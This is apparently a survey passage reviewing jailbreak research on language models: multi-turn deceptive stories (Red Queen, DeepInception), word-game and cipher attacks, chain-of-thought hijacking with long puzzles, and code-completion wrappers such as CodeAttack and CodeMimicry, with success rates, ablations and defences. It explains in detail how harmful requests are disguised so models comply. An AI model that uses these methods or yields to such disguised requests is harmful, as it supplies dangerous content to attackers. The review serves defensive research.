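| Model | Plain request | One message | Three turns | Five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 10.9% | 21.3% | 27.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 1.3% | 29.6% | 38.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.8% | 36.8% | 13.4% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.9% | 20.4% | 52.4% | 77.1% |
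| GPT-4o mini | 0.6% | 49.1% | 30.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 64.7% | 87.6% | 85.2% |

The false story accounts for most of the effect on GPT-4o. Without it, three-turn conversations succeeded only 0.9% of the time. This control was crude, since it repeated the request after a stock reply, but the false story also worked in a single message. Spreading the story over several turns usually raised the success rate against the larger models and sometimes lowered it against the smaller ones.

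When the attack took several turns, the larger model in each pair was more vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to mismatched generalisation, because larger models follow the scenario better and write more competent plans. Smaller models sometimes misunderstood the scenario and produced meaningless plans, which partly explains why they appeared safer.

The rates also depend on a judging prompt that Jiang and colleagues wrote for this attack. Older judges often missed harmful answers that came with a warning. The new prompt told the judging model to look for detailed plans or "suspicious hints", and the model then agreed with people on 96 of 100 sample answers. By this measure, Red Queen succeeded more often than earlier attacks, including DeepInception, on nine of the ten models. However, the comparison used the police scenario, which the researchers had chosen because it performed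 well.

To defend against the same attack, Jiang and colleagues collected 11,200 successful attacks, paired them with safe answers and trained three Llama 3.1 models to prefer the safe ones. The attack's success rate fell from 50.2% to 0.1% on the largest model and to just over 1% on the other two, with little change in general ability. But the training examples came from the same 40 scenario versions as the test, so the models may have learned to recognise these stories. The tests of general ability also did not measure how the retrained models treat someone who really is worried about a friend.

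### Obedience or distance?

Some experiments find behaviour that looks like obedience. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models given the personas of Milgram's participants gave increasingly strong shocks when an authority told them to. Li and colleagues cite similar work to support their analogy. But a model can predict how people behaved in a famous experiment, which its training data probably describes, without itself deferring to authority.

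*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) offers more direct evidence. When one AI agent made an unsafe request to another, the second agent was more likely to comply if it had the lower status. But the agents had assigned positions, so the result could reflect what models have learned about how subordinates behave.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows that such resemblances can be misleading. Bose adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear a group give an obviously wrong answer and often repeat it. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B never conformed when the prompt presented the task as routine, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Bose reported no test of Milgram's experiment, but a model could reproduce that result for the same reason.

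DeepInception differs from Milgram's experiment because its prompt openly asks for fiction, whereas Milgram's volunteers believed they were hurting a real person. The prompt also contains no figure like the experimenter, and the ablations varied the story rather than the user's authority. On the 11 reasoning models that Ma and colleagues tested, a prompt that appealed to authority succeeded only 20.4% of the time on average, compared with 23.4% for an appeal to logic. DeepInception did much better than both. This is a loose test of obedience, since invoking an authority is different from giving an order.

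The most useful evidence comes from requests made after the story ended. If DeepInception put a model into an obedient state, the model should keep obeying when the user drops the fiction. Li and colleagues followed the attack with new, plain requests and say that the model stayed compliant, but most of their results are evidence against this. After two plain requests, the harmfulness score had fallen from 41.6% to 27.2% on GPT-4, from 55.6% to 31.9% on GPT-3.5 and from 71.2% to 50.9% on Vicuna. It rose only on Falcon.

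When the follow-up questions stayed on the story's topic, the scores rose instead. On a different set of requests, GPT-4's score went from 24.0% to 53.0% after three questions. This suggests that the effect depends more on the story than on a lasting change in the model. The Milgram analogy may still partly hold, because the questions escalate gradually, as the voltages did.

The plan's distance from the real world explains much of this at least as well. A model may recognise that a plan is harmful but treat it as less serious when it belongs to a story, as the models in the relay study seemed to do. Bose cites work in which reasoning models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised that a prompt was unreal.

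But fictional distance cannot explain why Red Queen works, because its user insists that the danger is real. Obedience doesn't explain it well either. The police scenarios were especially effective, which could reflect deference to the police, but an officer also has a believable reason to ask. In both Red Queen and DeepInception, the plan belongs to someone other than the user, and the request appears to serve a good cause. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the plan the same and changing, one at a time, whether the story is presented as real, whose plan it is and how much authority the user has.

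## How do word games hide a request in plain sight?

A word game, unlike role-play or a fictional plan, removes the word that would reveal the request and makes the model supply it. Someone who wants the bakery's recipe might ask the assistant how the bakery makes its "[blank]", and add that the missing word has seven letters and means something crisp that people dip in tea.

A filter that searches the prompt for "biscuit" finds nothing. The full forbidden question appears only when the model solves the clues and puts the word back into the sentence, after the check on the prompt has finished. A check on the answer could still catch the recipe. The model could also refuse once it has decoded the question, but it often answers anyway.

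Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *The TIP of the Iceberg*, place word games in a wider family that they call "Task-in-Prompt" attacks. The attacker sends

x* = x_task + E(u).

Here u is the harmful request, E(u) is an encoded version that looks harmless, and x_task is the instruction for recovering u from E(u). Attackers often encode only the words that reveal the harm.

This definition grew out of doubts about an earlier attack, ArtPrompt, which takes the word that would reveal the request and draws it as a picture made of keyboard characters. Its inventors thought it worked because models look for meaning in text and miss its shape. Berezin and colleagues reply that models are generally bad at reading such pictures, and that ArtPrompt guides the model through the decoding anyway. If so, the pictures are not essential, and any puzzle the model can solve might work as well.

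### Obscuring the question and the answer

WordGame, a 2024 attack by Zhang and colleagues, disguises a harmful request in two ways. Query obfuscation removes the word most likely to trigger a refusal. Response obfuscation has the model write something harmless first, so its answer opens in a way that safety training did not cover.

The case for response obfuscation rests on the way preference training makes a refusal more probable relative to a harmful answer. One common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

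loss = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))].

Here x is the harmful query, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π_ref is the same probability before this training. β controls how far training can move the model from its starting point, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the dataset.

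The formula includes only those two answers, so Zhang and colleagues expect the training to have little effect on an answer that opens with a puzzle. The formula doesn't prove this, because models generalise beyond their training examples, but it does show that the training doesn't directly target such answers.

In WordGame, a second model picks the most obviously malicious word in a request and writes hints for it. The hints tend to be more about the word's spelling, sound and use than its meaning. The target model must explain each hint before responding to the request. A stronger version, WordGame+, adds unrelated questions on subjects such as history and science, so that the whole reply looks like a completed quiz.

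Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on the 520 requests in AdvBench, with up to five attempts at each. WordGame succeeded on 71.4% of requests with GPT-4 and 36.5% with Claude 3. WordGame+ succeeded on 77.5% and 83.1%. They then built the prompt up in stages, using a random tenth of the requests:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
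| Word game | 98% | 62% | 68% | 38% |
| Word game, hints explained first | 100% | 74% | 80% | 46% |
| The same, plus unrelated questions | 96% | 86% | 78% | 76% |

Hiding the word was almost enough by itself to jailbreak GPT-3.5. On Claude 3, hiding the word produced only half of the final success rate, and the unrelated questions added 30 points. The same questions slightly lowered the rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to the added complexity, but in a sample of about 50 requests they amount to only one or two answers.

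Each row of the table keeps everything from the row above, so the experiment never measures response obfuscation alone. Zhang and colleagues came closest to a separate test when they added an unrelated task to two older attacks that already disguised the query. The success rate of a word-substitution cipher rose from 6% to 68% on Claude 3, and that of a guessing game called Puzzler rose from 0% to 46%. The choice of questions mattered little, since the lowest success rate on Claude 3 across five randomly drawn sets was 72%. This supports the idea that the questions work because they come first, whatever they are about. Zhang and colleagues did not try a plainly worded harmful request after a quiz, which would show whether the quiz matters when the harmful word is visible.

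WordGame+ still worked a year later, though less reliably. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested it in *MetaCipher* on two collections of 100 requests each. On JailbreakBench, a single attempt succeeded 37% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ten attempts raised these rates to 52% and 45%. On MaliciousInstruct, ten attempts raised them to 94% and 88%. Different judges scored the two collections, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Chen and colleagues note that WordGame hides a single word, while longer requests often contain several that could prompt a refusal.

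### What the first words of an answer decide

Response obfuscation makes sense if models settle on a refusal in the first few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found good evidence that many models did. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

They also tested models without safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had learned in pretraining that a refusal normally continues as a refusal. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making such an opening more likely.

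To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each token. For token k the comparison is

D_KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k)),

where x is the request and y_<k is the answer so far. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so the trained models behaved much like the untrained ones once a harmful answer was under way. As the researchers supplied more of the harmful answer in advance, the trained models went from almost never completing it to doing so more than half the time.

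The quiz answers take up these first few tokens. When the model reaches the harmful question, it is partway through a list of answers, so another answer is a more natural continuation than a refusal. WordGame starts the response with harmless text, whereas Qi and colleagues used harmful text, but both attacks prevent the response from opening with a refusal.

Models may still recognise some of the harm in a disguised request. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports that models sometimes add a disclaimer after writing harmful content, and takes this as a sign that they recognise the harm but prioritise fluent, consistent text. That would match the relay study of role-play, in which the internal warning was still present but had weakened by the start of the answer. But a disclaimer could also be a stylistic habit, so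 it is weaker evidence than a measurement of the model's internal state.

Qi and colleagues proposed training models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made models more robust against several attacks on the opening of an answer. *ShallowDefend*, published in October 2026, still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense.

### Word searches, anagrams and riddles

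Later word games hide more of the request. *PUZZLED* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) removes three to six words, depending on the sentence's length. It hides plainly harmful words and other important nouns and verbs, so that the topic is hard to recognise. A request to the bakery's assistant might be missing "secret", "recipe" and "biscuit".

The model then has to find the words in one of three puzzles. The word search hides them in a grid of letters. The anagram runs them together and shuffles all the letters. The crossword, which has no grid, uses symbols in place of letters that several of the words share, so solving one word helps with the others. The model also gets clues to the words' length, part of speech and meaning.

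With one attempt per AdvBench request, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on GPT-4.1, 94.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 92.3% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 86.7% on GPT-4o and 74.2% on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success. The 88.8% average somewhat overstates the attack's success because it uses the best puzzle type for each model, such as anagrams for the two GPT models, the word search for Gemini and the crossword for Claude. Each puzzle type still averaged more than 75% across the five models. ReNeLLM, the best older method in the comparison, averaged 61.7%.

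Hiding more words only partly explains the high rates. On another collection of requests, Ahn and Lee hid a single word in every attack. Their puzzles succeeded up to 63% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while earlier attacks that hide a word stayed below 10%. Working through a puzzle apparently adds to the effect of hiding the word.

Berezin and colleagues compared a broader range of tasks in a benchmark called PHRYGE. It has ten encodings, including Morse code, Base64, riddles and short Python programs, and four goals: counterfeiting money, pirating a film, self-harm and writing an abusive message. Each combination has three difficulty levels. The easy version includes the solution, the medium version names the method, and the hard version gives no help. All six models refused the plain requests in each of 100 trials.

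These are the success rates for counterfeiting, averaged over the ten encodings, when the prompt attributed the instructions to a criminal:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.3% | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.3% | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 79.1% | 65.2% | 32.7% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 86.9% | 32.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.9% | 74.9% | 71.6% |

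The averages combine encodings with very different success rates. Riddles worked on GPT-4o 54% of the time at the medium level and 48% at the hard level, while no other encoding exceeded 28%. Berezin and colleagues think riddles work well because they convey meaning indirectly, without explicit steps for decoding it.

The attack succeeded less often on GPT-4o when the prompt included the imaginary criminal. Without that framing, the average success rates for counterfeiting requests rose to 16.9%, 37.3% and 36.3%. Berezin and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the model against such well-known framings. On most of the other models, the framing made the attack more successful, so combining two disguises can help or hurt an attack, depending on the model's training.

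A Llama model judged these answers, and its judgments matched a manual check on 92 of 100. The benchmark covers only four goals, and the results varied a good deal between them. Models generally complied more often when asked to write an abusive message than when asked for advice on self-harm.

### Neither too easy nor too hard

For a word game to succeed, the model must solve the puzzle and then comply:

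P(success) = P(solves the puzzle) × P(complies | has solved it).

Making the puzzle harder lowers the chance that the assistant solves it but may raise the chance that it then complies with the request. Suppose the bakery's assistant solves an easy clue 95% of the time but then gives the recipe only 10% of the time, so the attack succeeds 9.5% of the time. With a harder clue, the figures might be 80% and 50%, and the attack would succeed 40% of the time. If the clue is so obscure that the assistant solves it only 20% of the time, the attack can succeed at most 20% of the time.

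Several experiments found this pattern. Ahn and Lee varied the number of hidden words from one to six. As the number rose, Claude 3.7 Sonnet became steadily more vulnerable, but the attack's success rate on the small Llama model fell sharply, especially with the crossword. When Chen and colleagues sorted the failures of their own attack, they had to count wrong solutions separately from refusals, because a model that misreads a clue will answer about something else and so avoid the harmful request only by accident.

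In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) taught models an invented code within the conversation and adjusted its difficulty by varying how many letters it changed. The attack worked best when the code changed a moderate number of letters. With fewer changes, the models understood the request and often refused it, while with more, they stopped refusing but gave incoherent or useless answers.

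Their explanation, unlike mismatched generalisation, is that translating the code, answering the question and judging its safety compete for a limited amount of computation, so a hard enough code leaves too little for the safety judgement. In support, they found that harder codes also lowered the models' scores on an ordinary knowledge test. This shows that the codes burden the models, but safety could still suffer because the code is unfamiliar rather than because of that burden.

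PHRYGE fits the pattern less well than it first appears to. Mistral Nemo and Phi-3.5 mini did worse as the puzzles became harder, as one would expect of weaker solvers. GPT-4o strongly resisted the easy versions, but it may have reacted to the word that reveals the request, since the easy version includes the solution and leaves the model nothing to reconstruct. Berezin and colleagues instead attribute the resistance to an overly simple task alerting the model.

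It is less certain whether stronger models are more vulnerable overall. Ahn and Lee's attack succeeded most often on the largest of their five models, GPT-4.1, and least often on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, but they acknowledge that the sizes of the commercial models are hearsay. In a test of 35 requests, Huang and colleagues found that the more capable model in a family usually had the higher peak success rate. In their larger test of 320 requests, however, the attack succeeded more often on GPT-4o mini (64.1%) than on GPT-4o (59.1%), and more often on Claude 3 Haiku than on the larger Claude 3 Opus.

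A word game works only if the model can solve it, but safety training can make a model resist even puzzles it can solve. Llama 3.2 3B resisted the PHRYGE attacks far better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, even though it could solve at least the simplest puzzles. Berezin and colleagues credit its stronger safety measures.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, which gives it a chance to notice what it has decoded. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes an example from the company's o1 model. The user sent a request in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, and told the model to answer without showing the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, compared it with OpenAI's safety policies, and concluded that the user was trying to trick it. It then refused. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason about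 those policies and chose the example to illustrate that training.

In wider tests of 21 ciphers, including riddle-like clues, on 12 models, Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage for simple codes. The reasoning models, apart from DeepSeek-R1, were much more resistant than the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models decoding the request before rejecting it. Even so, for 45% of requests, at least one of the 21 ciphers worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust model. The figure was above 93% for every model without a reasoning stage.

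Harder codes can reverse the advantage. *Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied one to six ciphers in succession and tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning appeared to help the model resist a single cipher, but with two or more, the attack succeeded more often with reasoning on. The success rate peaked at two ciphers without reasoning and at three with it, where it exceeded 65%. The peak moved because reasoning let the model cope with harder codes.

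The same study shows how quickly simple codes went out of date. Base64 worked on GPT-4 about a third of the time in 2023 but never on o4-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When an automatic procedure chose the combinations of ciphers, the full attack succeeded on 80.8% of requests to o4-mini and 85.6% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This success was not due to the ciphers alone, because the prompts also told a story about a novelist who had run out of ideas. Heavy encoding may also make the answers worse, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) considers separating decoding from reasoning as a way to limit this loss of quality.

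The first words of a reasoning model's chain of thought may also affect whether it refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied requests for which the outcome depended on the chain of thought. In a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the opening sentence often determined the outcome. With one request about how to commit a crime, the model refused in all 15 trials when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to do this. It almost always complied when the reasoning began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it. A puzzle may encourage this second kind of opening, since it gives the model something to figure out, though the paper did not test puzzles. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety, the decision formed more gradually.

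Long puzzles can weaken refusal even when solving them reveals nothing harmful. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) put the harmful request at the end of a demanding but harmless puzzle, such as a Sudoku or a logic grid, and used a second model to refine the prompt after each failure. On 100 requests, the attack success rate was 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on both o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, and 100% on Grok 3 Mini.

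Zhao and colleagues call the proposed mechanism "refusal dilution". They found a direction in the internal states of Qwen3-14B that influenced refusal. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They then placed the same puzzle before different requests and stopped the reasoning at six lengths, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. The refusal signal weakened for harmful requests as the reasoning grew longer, but hardly changed for harmless ones. On their account, the model pays less attention to the harmful words as the puzzle takes up more of the text it has to consider. This resembles response obfuscation in WordGame+, except that the harmless work is in the reasoning instead of the answer.

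The reasoning effort a user selects is a poor predictor of how often the attack succeeds. On GPT-5-mini, it succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With 50 requests, the largest difference is four answers. Another attack, *GAMBIT* (2026), targets models that accept images and disguises requests as a game. Its results also suggest that reasoning models are more vulnerable.

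These findings are compatible with the refusals that Chen and colleagues observed, because the two kinds of puzzle affect the model differently. Decoding a short cipher focuses the model on the harmful request just before it either refuses or complies. A long logic puzzle directs the model's processing to something else, and the request comes when the signal to refuse is at its weakest.

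## Why would an unfinished program draw out an answer that a plain question does not?

A code-completion wrapper can leave every word of the request in place, unlike a word game, which makes the model work out a missing word. The wrapper changes the task from replying to a question, which the model can do by refusing, to completing a program. The request becomes a piece of data in that program, and the answer is whatever belongs in an empty part of the code.

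In the bakery example, the program stores the question about the recipe as text, and the assistant fills an empty list with the steps. Anyone can then read the recipe in the list without running the program.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) suggests that safety training may not prepare a model for unfinished programs, because the preferred answer in the training data is usually a refusal in ordinary language. The model therefore gets little practice at answering safely when the expected answer is code. It can still refuse in prose, but the task gives it no obvious place to do so.

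### The three parts of CodeAttack

ReNeLLM used code as one of several scenarios, but CodeAttack, by Ren and colleagues, made it the whole disguise. Its prompt has three parts:

- Input encoding stores the request in a common data structure. A string holds the whole sentence. A queue holds the words one by one, in order. A stack works like a pile of plates, where the last item added comes off first, so the prompt lists the words in reverse.
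- Task understanding is an unfinished function for recovering the request from the data structure. By writing it, the model works out what the request is.
- Output specification is an empty list that the model must fill with the steps for carrying out the request.

Ren and colleagues tried each encoding once on each of the 520 requests in AdvBench, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are the attack success rates:

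| Model | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude-1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude-2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7b | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama-2-70b | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-70b | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

The paper's headline result is a success rate above 80% on all eight models, but it uses the best encoding for each model. No single encoding reached 80% on all of them.

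### Distance from ordinary language

Ren and colleagues explain these results by arguing that safety training should carry over less well to prompts that look less like ordinary language. They ranked the string as closest to prose and the stack as furthest from it, and the average success rate rises in that order.

The results for individual models are less consistent. The stack was far more effective than the queue on both versions of GPT-4 and on Claude-2, but it was the least effective encoding on GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and CodeLlama. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models had trouble rebuilding the reversed sentence and often mistook its first word for the whole task. As with word games, the disguise has to be unfamiliar enough to avoid a refusal but simple enough for the model to understand.

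The ablations changed one part of the prompt at a time, using 50 requests and four models. The request was in a string throughout:

| Version of the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (November 2023) | Claude-1 | Claude-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design in Python | 90% | 12% | 92% | 24% |
| A comment replaces the function | 94% | 2% | 60% | 2% |
| A comment replaces the list | 82% | 6% | 42% | 10% |
| C++ instead of Python | 90% | 16% | 92% | 72% |
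| Go instead of Python | 92% | 40% | 96% | 74% |

A comment is a note in ordinary language that a computer ignores when it runs the program. Replacing the function or the list with a comment lowered the success rate in seven of the eight comparisons. When a comment told the models to recover the request, Claude-1 tended to add ethical steps to its answer, while GPT-4 and Claude-2 tended to substitute a harmless task, such as listing healthy eating habits. Ren and colleagues conclude that wording closer to prose makes safety training more likely to take effect.

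They also argue that safety training carries over less well to less common programming languages, such as Go, which is much rarer than Python in public collections of code. But C++ is also common, and switching from Python to C++ raised the attack's success rate on Claude-2 almost as much as switching to Go did.

Later results also give little support to the idea that a language's rarity matters. *MultiCodeAttack* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested an older template attack, QueryAttack, in nine languages and formats. Across eight models, it succeeded 72% of the time in Python and 70% in Go, though the best language depended on the model. On GPT-4o, Python worked 64% of the time and JavaScript 16%. When Sun and colleagues removed the rarer languages from their own attack, its success rate on Llama-2-13B fell from 81% to 60%, but this also left the attack with fewer templates to try.

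Two groups have repeated CodeAttack's comparison of encodings on newer models. One was Sun and colleagues. The other was Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025), in *BreakFun*, who compared CodeAttack with a code-based attack of their own. The average rates were:

| Test | String | Queue or list | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, eight models | 51% | 68% | 78% |
| BreakFun, five models used through an online service | 30% | 29% | 76% |
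| BreakFun, seven smaller models run locally | 40% | 47% | 41% |
| MultiCodeAttack, eight models | 41% | 43% | 40% |

The gradual rise did not recur. On the five online models, splitting the request into separate words made no difference on average, but reversing them more than doubled the success rate. On the smaller models, the stack had no advantage, probably because many of them could not follow it. Distance from prose may still matter, but this ranking of the encodings does not predict success well.

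### Does the code hide the words?

The jump on the online models suggests a simpler explanation. The stack holds the request's words in reverse order, which makes the request hard to recognise, so it may work like a word game, hiding the harmful sentence until the model rebuilds it. CodeAttack cannot separate this effect from the effect of distance from prose, because its least prose-like encoding is also the hardest to read.

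But these attacks can work without hiding the words of the request. The string version of CodeAttack left the wording intact and still succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 89% with Claude-1. BreakFun is a better test because it deliberately leaves the request in plain words. It shows the model a harmless-looking program and asks what the program would print. The model has to invent the output, and the harmful answer appears there.

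On the 12 models that Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas tested with both attacks, BreakFun succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 56% for CodeAttack's stack. They then removed or changed parts of the BreakFun prompt on three of the smaller models:

| Version of the prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 94% |
| Without the innocent introduction | 86% |
| Without the instructions to reason step by step | 72% |
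| With neutral names for the parts of the output | 66% |
| Without the code structure | 35% |

Removing the code structure had the largest effect, although the request was readable with or without it. The structure seems to keep the model on the task. The names also mattered, because they indicated what sort of content to invent. With neutral names, the models often completed the exercise with harmless content.

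EquaCode gives similar evidence. Liang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *EquaCode*, write the request as an equation,

B + C + x = A,

where A is the request, B is a person, C is a tool and x stands for the missing steps. In the bakery's case, A would be making the secret biscuit, B a baker, C an oven and x the recipe. This is not real algebra, since nobody can subtract an oven from a biscuit, but it makes the recipe look like the solution to a problem. The full attack puts the equation inside an unfinished program.

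An ablation on 50 requests and six models compared the two disguises, an equation and code, with a plain-language prompt that asked for the same breakdown into person, tool and steps. The plain prompt succeeded 17% of the time, the equation 45%, the code 66% and the two disguises combined 87%. The request was readable in all four versions, so the form of the task made a large difference by itself. The equation's success also suggests that the weakness is not specific to code.

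Code may still obscure the meaning of words even when they remain readable. Ren and colleagues asked models to judge the safety of their own CodeAttack answers, first as code and then as text extracted from it. GPT-3.5 flagged 40% of the answers as harmful when they were code and 84% when they were text. Claude-2 flagged 68% and 84%. The models sometimes missed the harm and sometimes noticed it but did not accept that the code fulfilled the user's request. CodeLlama, by contrast, flagged nearly all the code and often declined to judge the text.

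Liang and colleagues measured how strongly each word of a prompt influenced the model's output. The harmful phrases had the most influence in a plain request, but words such as "code" and "steps" outweighed them when the request was presented as code. The paper illustrates this with a single request, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

### The habit of completing things

A third explanation is that models tend strongly to finish whatever they are given. To test this, Ren and colleagues put an ordinary sorting program in front of the CodeAttack prompt to make it look more like the code that models see in training. On 50 requests, the attack's success rate rose from 32% to 42% on GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude-2. Both models stayed at 0% when the same program was put in front of a plain request, so the presence of code alone was not enough to draw out an answer.

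Results for CodeLlama, a version of Llama-2-70b with further training on code, also fit this explanation. It complied with 93% of the requests stored as strings, compared with 40% for Llama-2-70b. But the extra training could have weakened its safety training in general, and the two models were almost equally vulnerable to requests stored in a queue.

Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, tested the habit more directly. They gave GPT-5.4 a series of worked examples, some of them harmful, and then a new request in plain words. When the examples were ordinary questions and answers, the model never complied. It complied 22% of the time when the same examples looked like Python functions, and 58% of the time when they were in a more abstract notation. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, ten for each of five requests.

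The model followed the harmful pattern only when its form was unlike an ordinary conversation, so the habit of completing patterns and this difference in form seem to work together here. Habit alone cannot explain the results, since a series of questions and answers is also a pattern to continue. Hidden words cannot explain them either, because the wording of the request stayed the same. The effect was weaker elsewhere. The most effective version succeeded in 24% of attempts on a broader set of 20 requests, and six of the ten OpenAI models in a separate survey never complied.

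Other evidence for the habit comes from inside the models. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak that changes only the position of a phrase inviting the model to continue. They looked for attention heads that affected the outcome and switched them off one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often.

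They next made selected heads five times as strong. On AdvBench, the attack normally succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 16.0% of the time. Strengthening three safety heads reduced this to 4.4%, while strengthening three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. This is causal evidence of a conflict between continuing and refusing. But the experiments covered only two small models and answers of at most 32 tokens. The jailbreak also did not use code, so it is unknown whether an unfinished program acts on the same heads.

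### Instructions inside and around the code

*CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, September 2026) shows how much a code-based attack can depend on ordinary language. The attack uses a second model to write a new unfinished program for each request. The harmful purpose appears in the program's names and comments, and the attack sends the program to the target model inside a fixed instruction to complete it.

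On GPT-4o, the full prompt succeeded 90% of the time. Paraphrasing the fixed instruction lowered the rate to 72%. With only a short request to complete the code, the rate was 40%, and with no instruction it was 36%. Removing only the part of the instruction that told the model not to refuse lowered the rate to 32%. Most of the attack's success on GPT-4o therefore depended on the order not to refuse, which is a typical case of competing objectives.

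The comments inside the program also mattered. An automatic filter that removed them cut CodeMimicry's success rate from 90% to 20% on GPT-4o, from 96% to 22% on Llama 3.1 70B and from 98% to 26% on Llama 3.3 70B. Under the distance explanation, removing the comments should have made the prompt more dangerous, because it left the program further from ordinary language. The success rate probably fell because the comments specified what the models should write, and without them the program no longer contained a clear request.

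Liang and colleagues also examined the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared 50 attack programs that the model had refused to complete, 50 that it had completed and 50 harmless programs, using the state at the last token of each prompt. If μ is the average state of a group, the direction associated with refusal is

v = (μ_refused − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_refused − μ_harmless‖,

and a group's score is μ · v. The refused programs scored high, and the successful attacks scored about the same as harmless code. When the researchers pushed the model's state towards that of the refused programs, it began to refuse attacks it had previously completed. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-70B.

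These results don't show that the model mistook the attacks for harmless code. The researchers sorted the prompts by whether the model refused them, so the direction might represent the model's decision to refuse rather than its recognition of harm. They also measured only the last token, so they could have missed a warning signal that appeared at the request and faded before then, as in the relay study of role-play.

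The three explanations are probably all partly right, but they don't apply equally to every model. Hiding the words seems to matter most on models that resist a readable request, such as GPT-4 and Claude-2. When the request is readable, the completion task and the instructions around it seem to be the main reasons the model answers. The effect of distance from ordinary language is the hardest to isolate, because changing a prompt's form usually also changes how readable it is and what the model has to complete.

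### Newer models and newer attacks

Developers seem to have closed much of the gap that the original CodeAttack prompt exploited. When Liang and colleagues tried it on 50 AdvBench requests, it succeeded on only 6% with GPT-5-chat and 4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer code-based attacks still worked on models from 2024 and 2025:

| Attack | Models tested | Attempts per request | Average success rate |
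|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | Five GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models | One | 91.2% |
| EquaCode | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok-3 | One | 97.6% |
| MultiCodeAttack | Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Up to eight rounds of variants | 93.4% |
| CodeMimicry | Eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to five | 96.3% |

The rates are not directly comparable because EquaCode and CodeMimicry count only answers that receive the highest harm score, while MultiCodeAttack also counts those that receive the second-highest. The rates also depend on the number of attempts allowed. CodeMimicry succeeded on 75.5% of requests on the first try.

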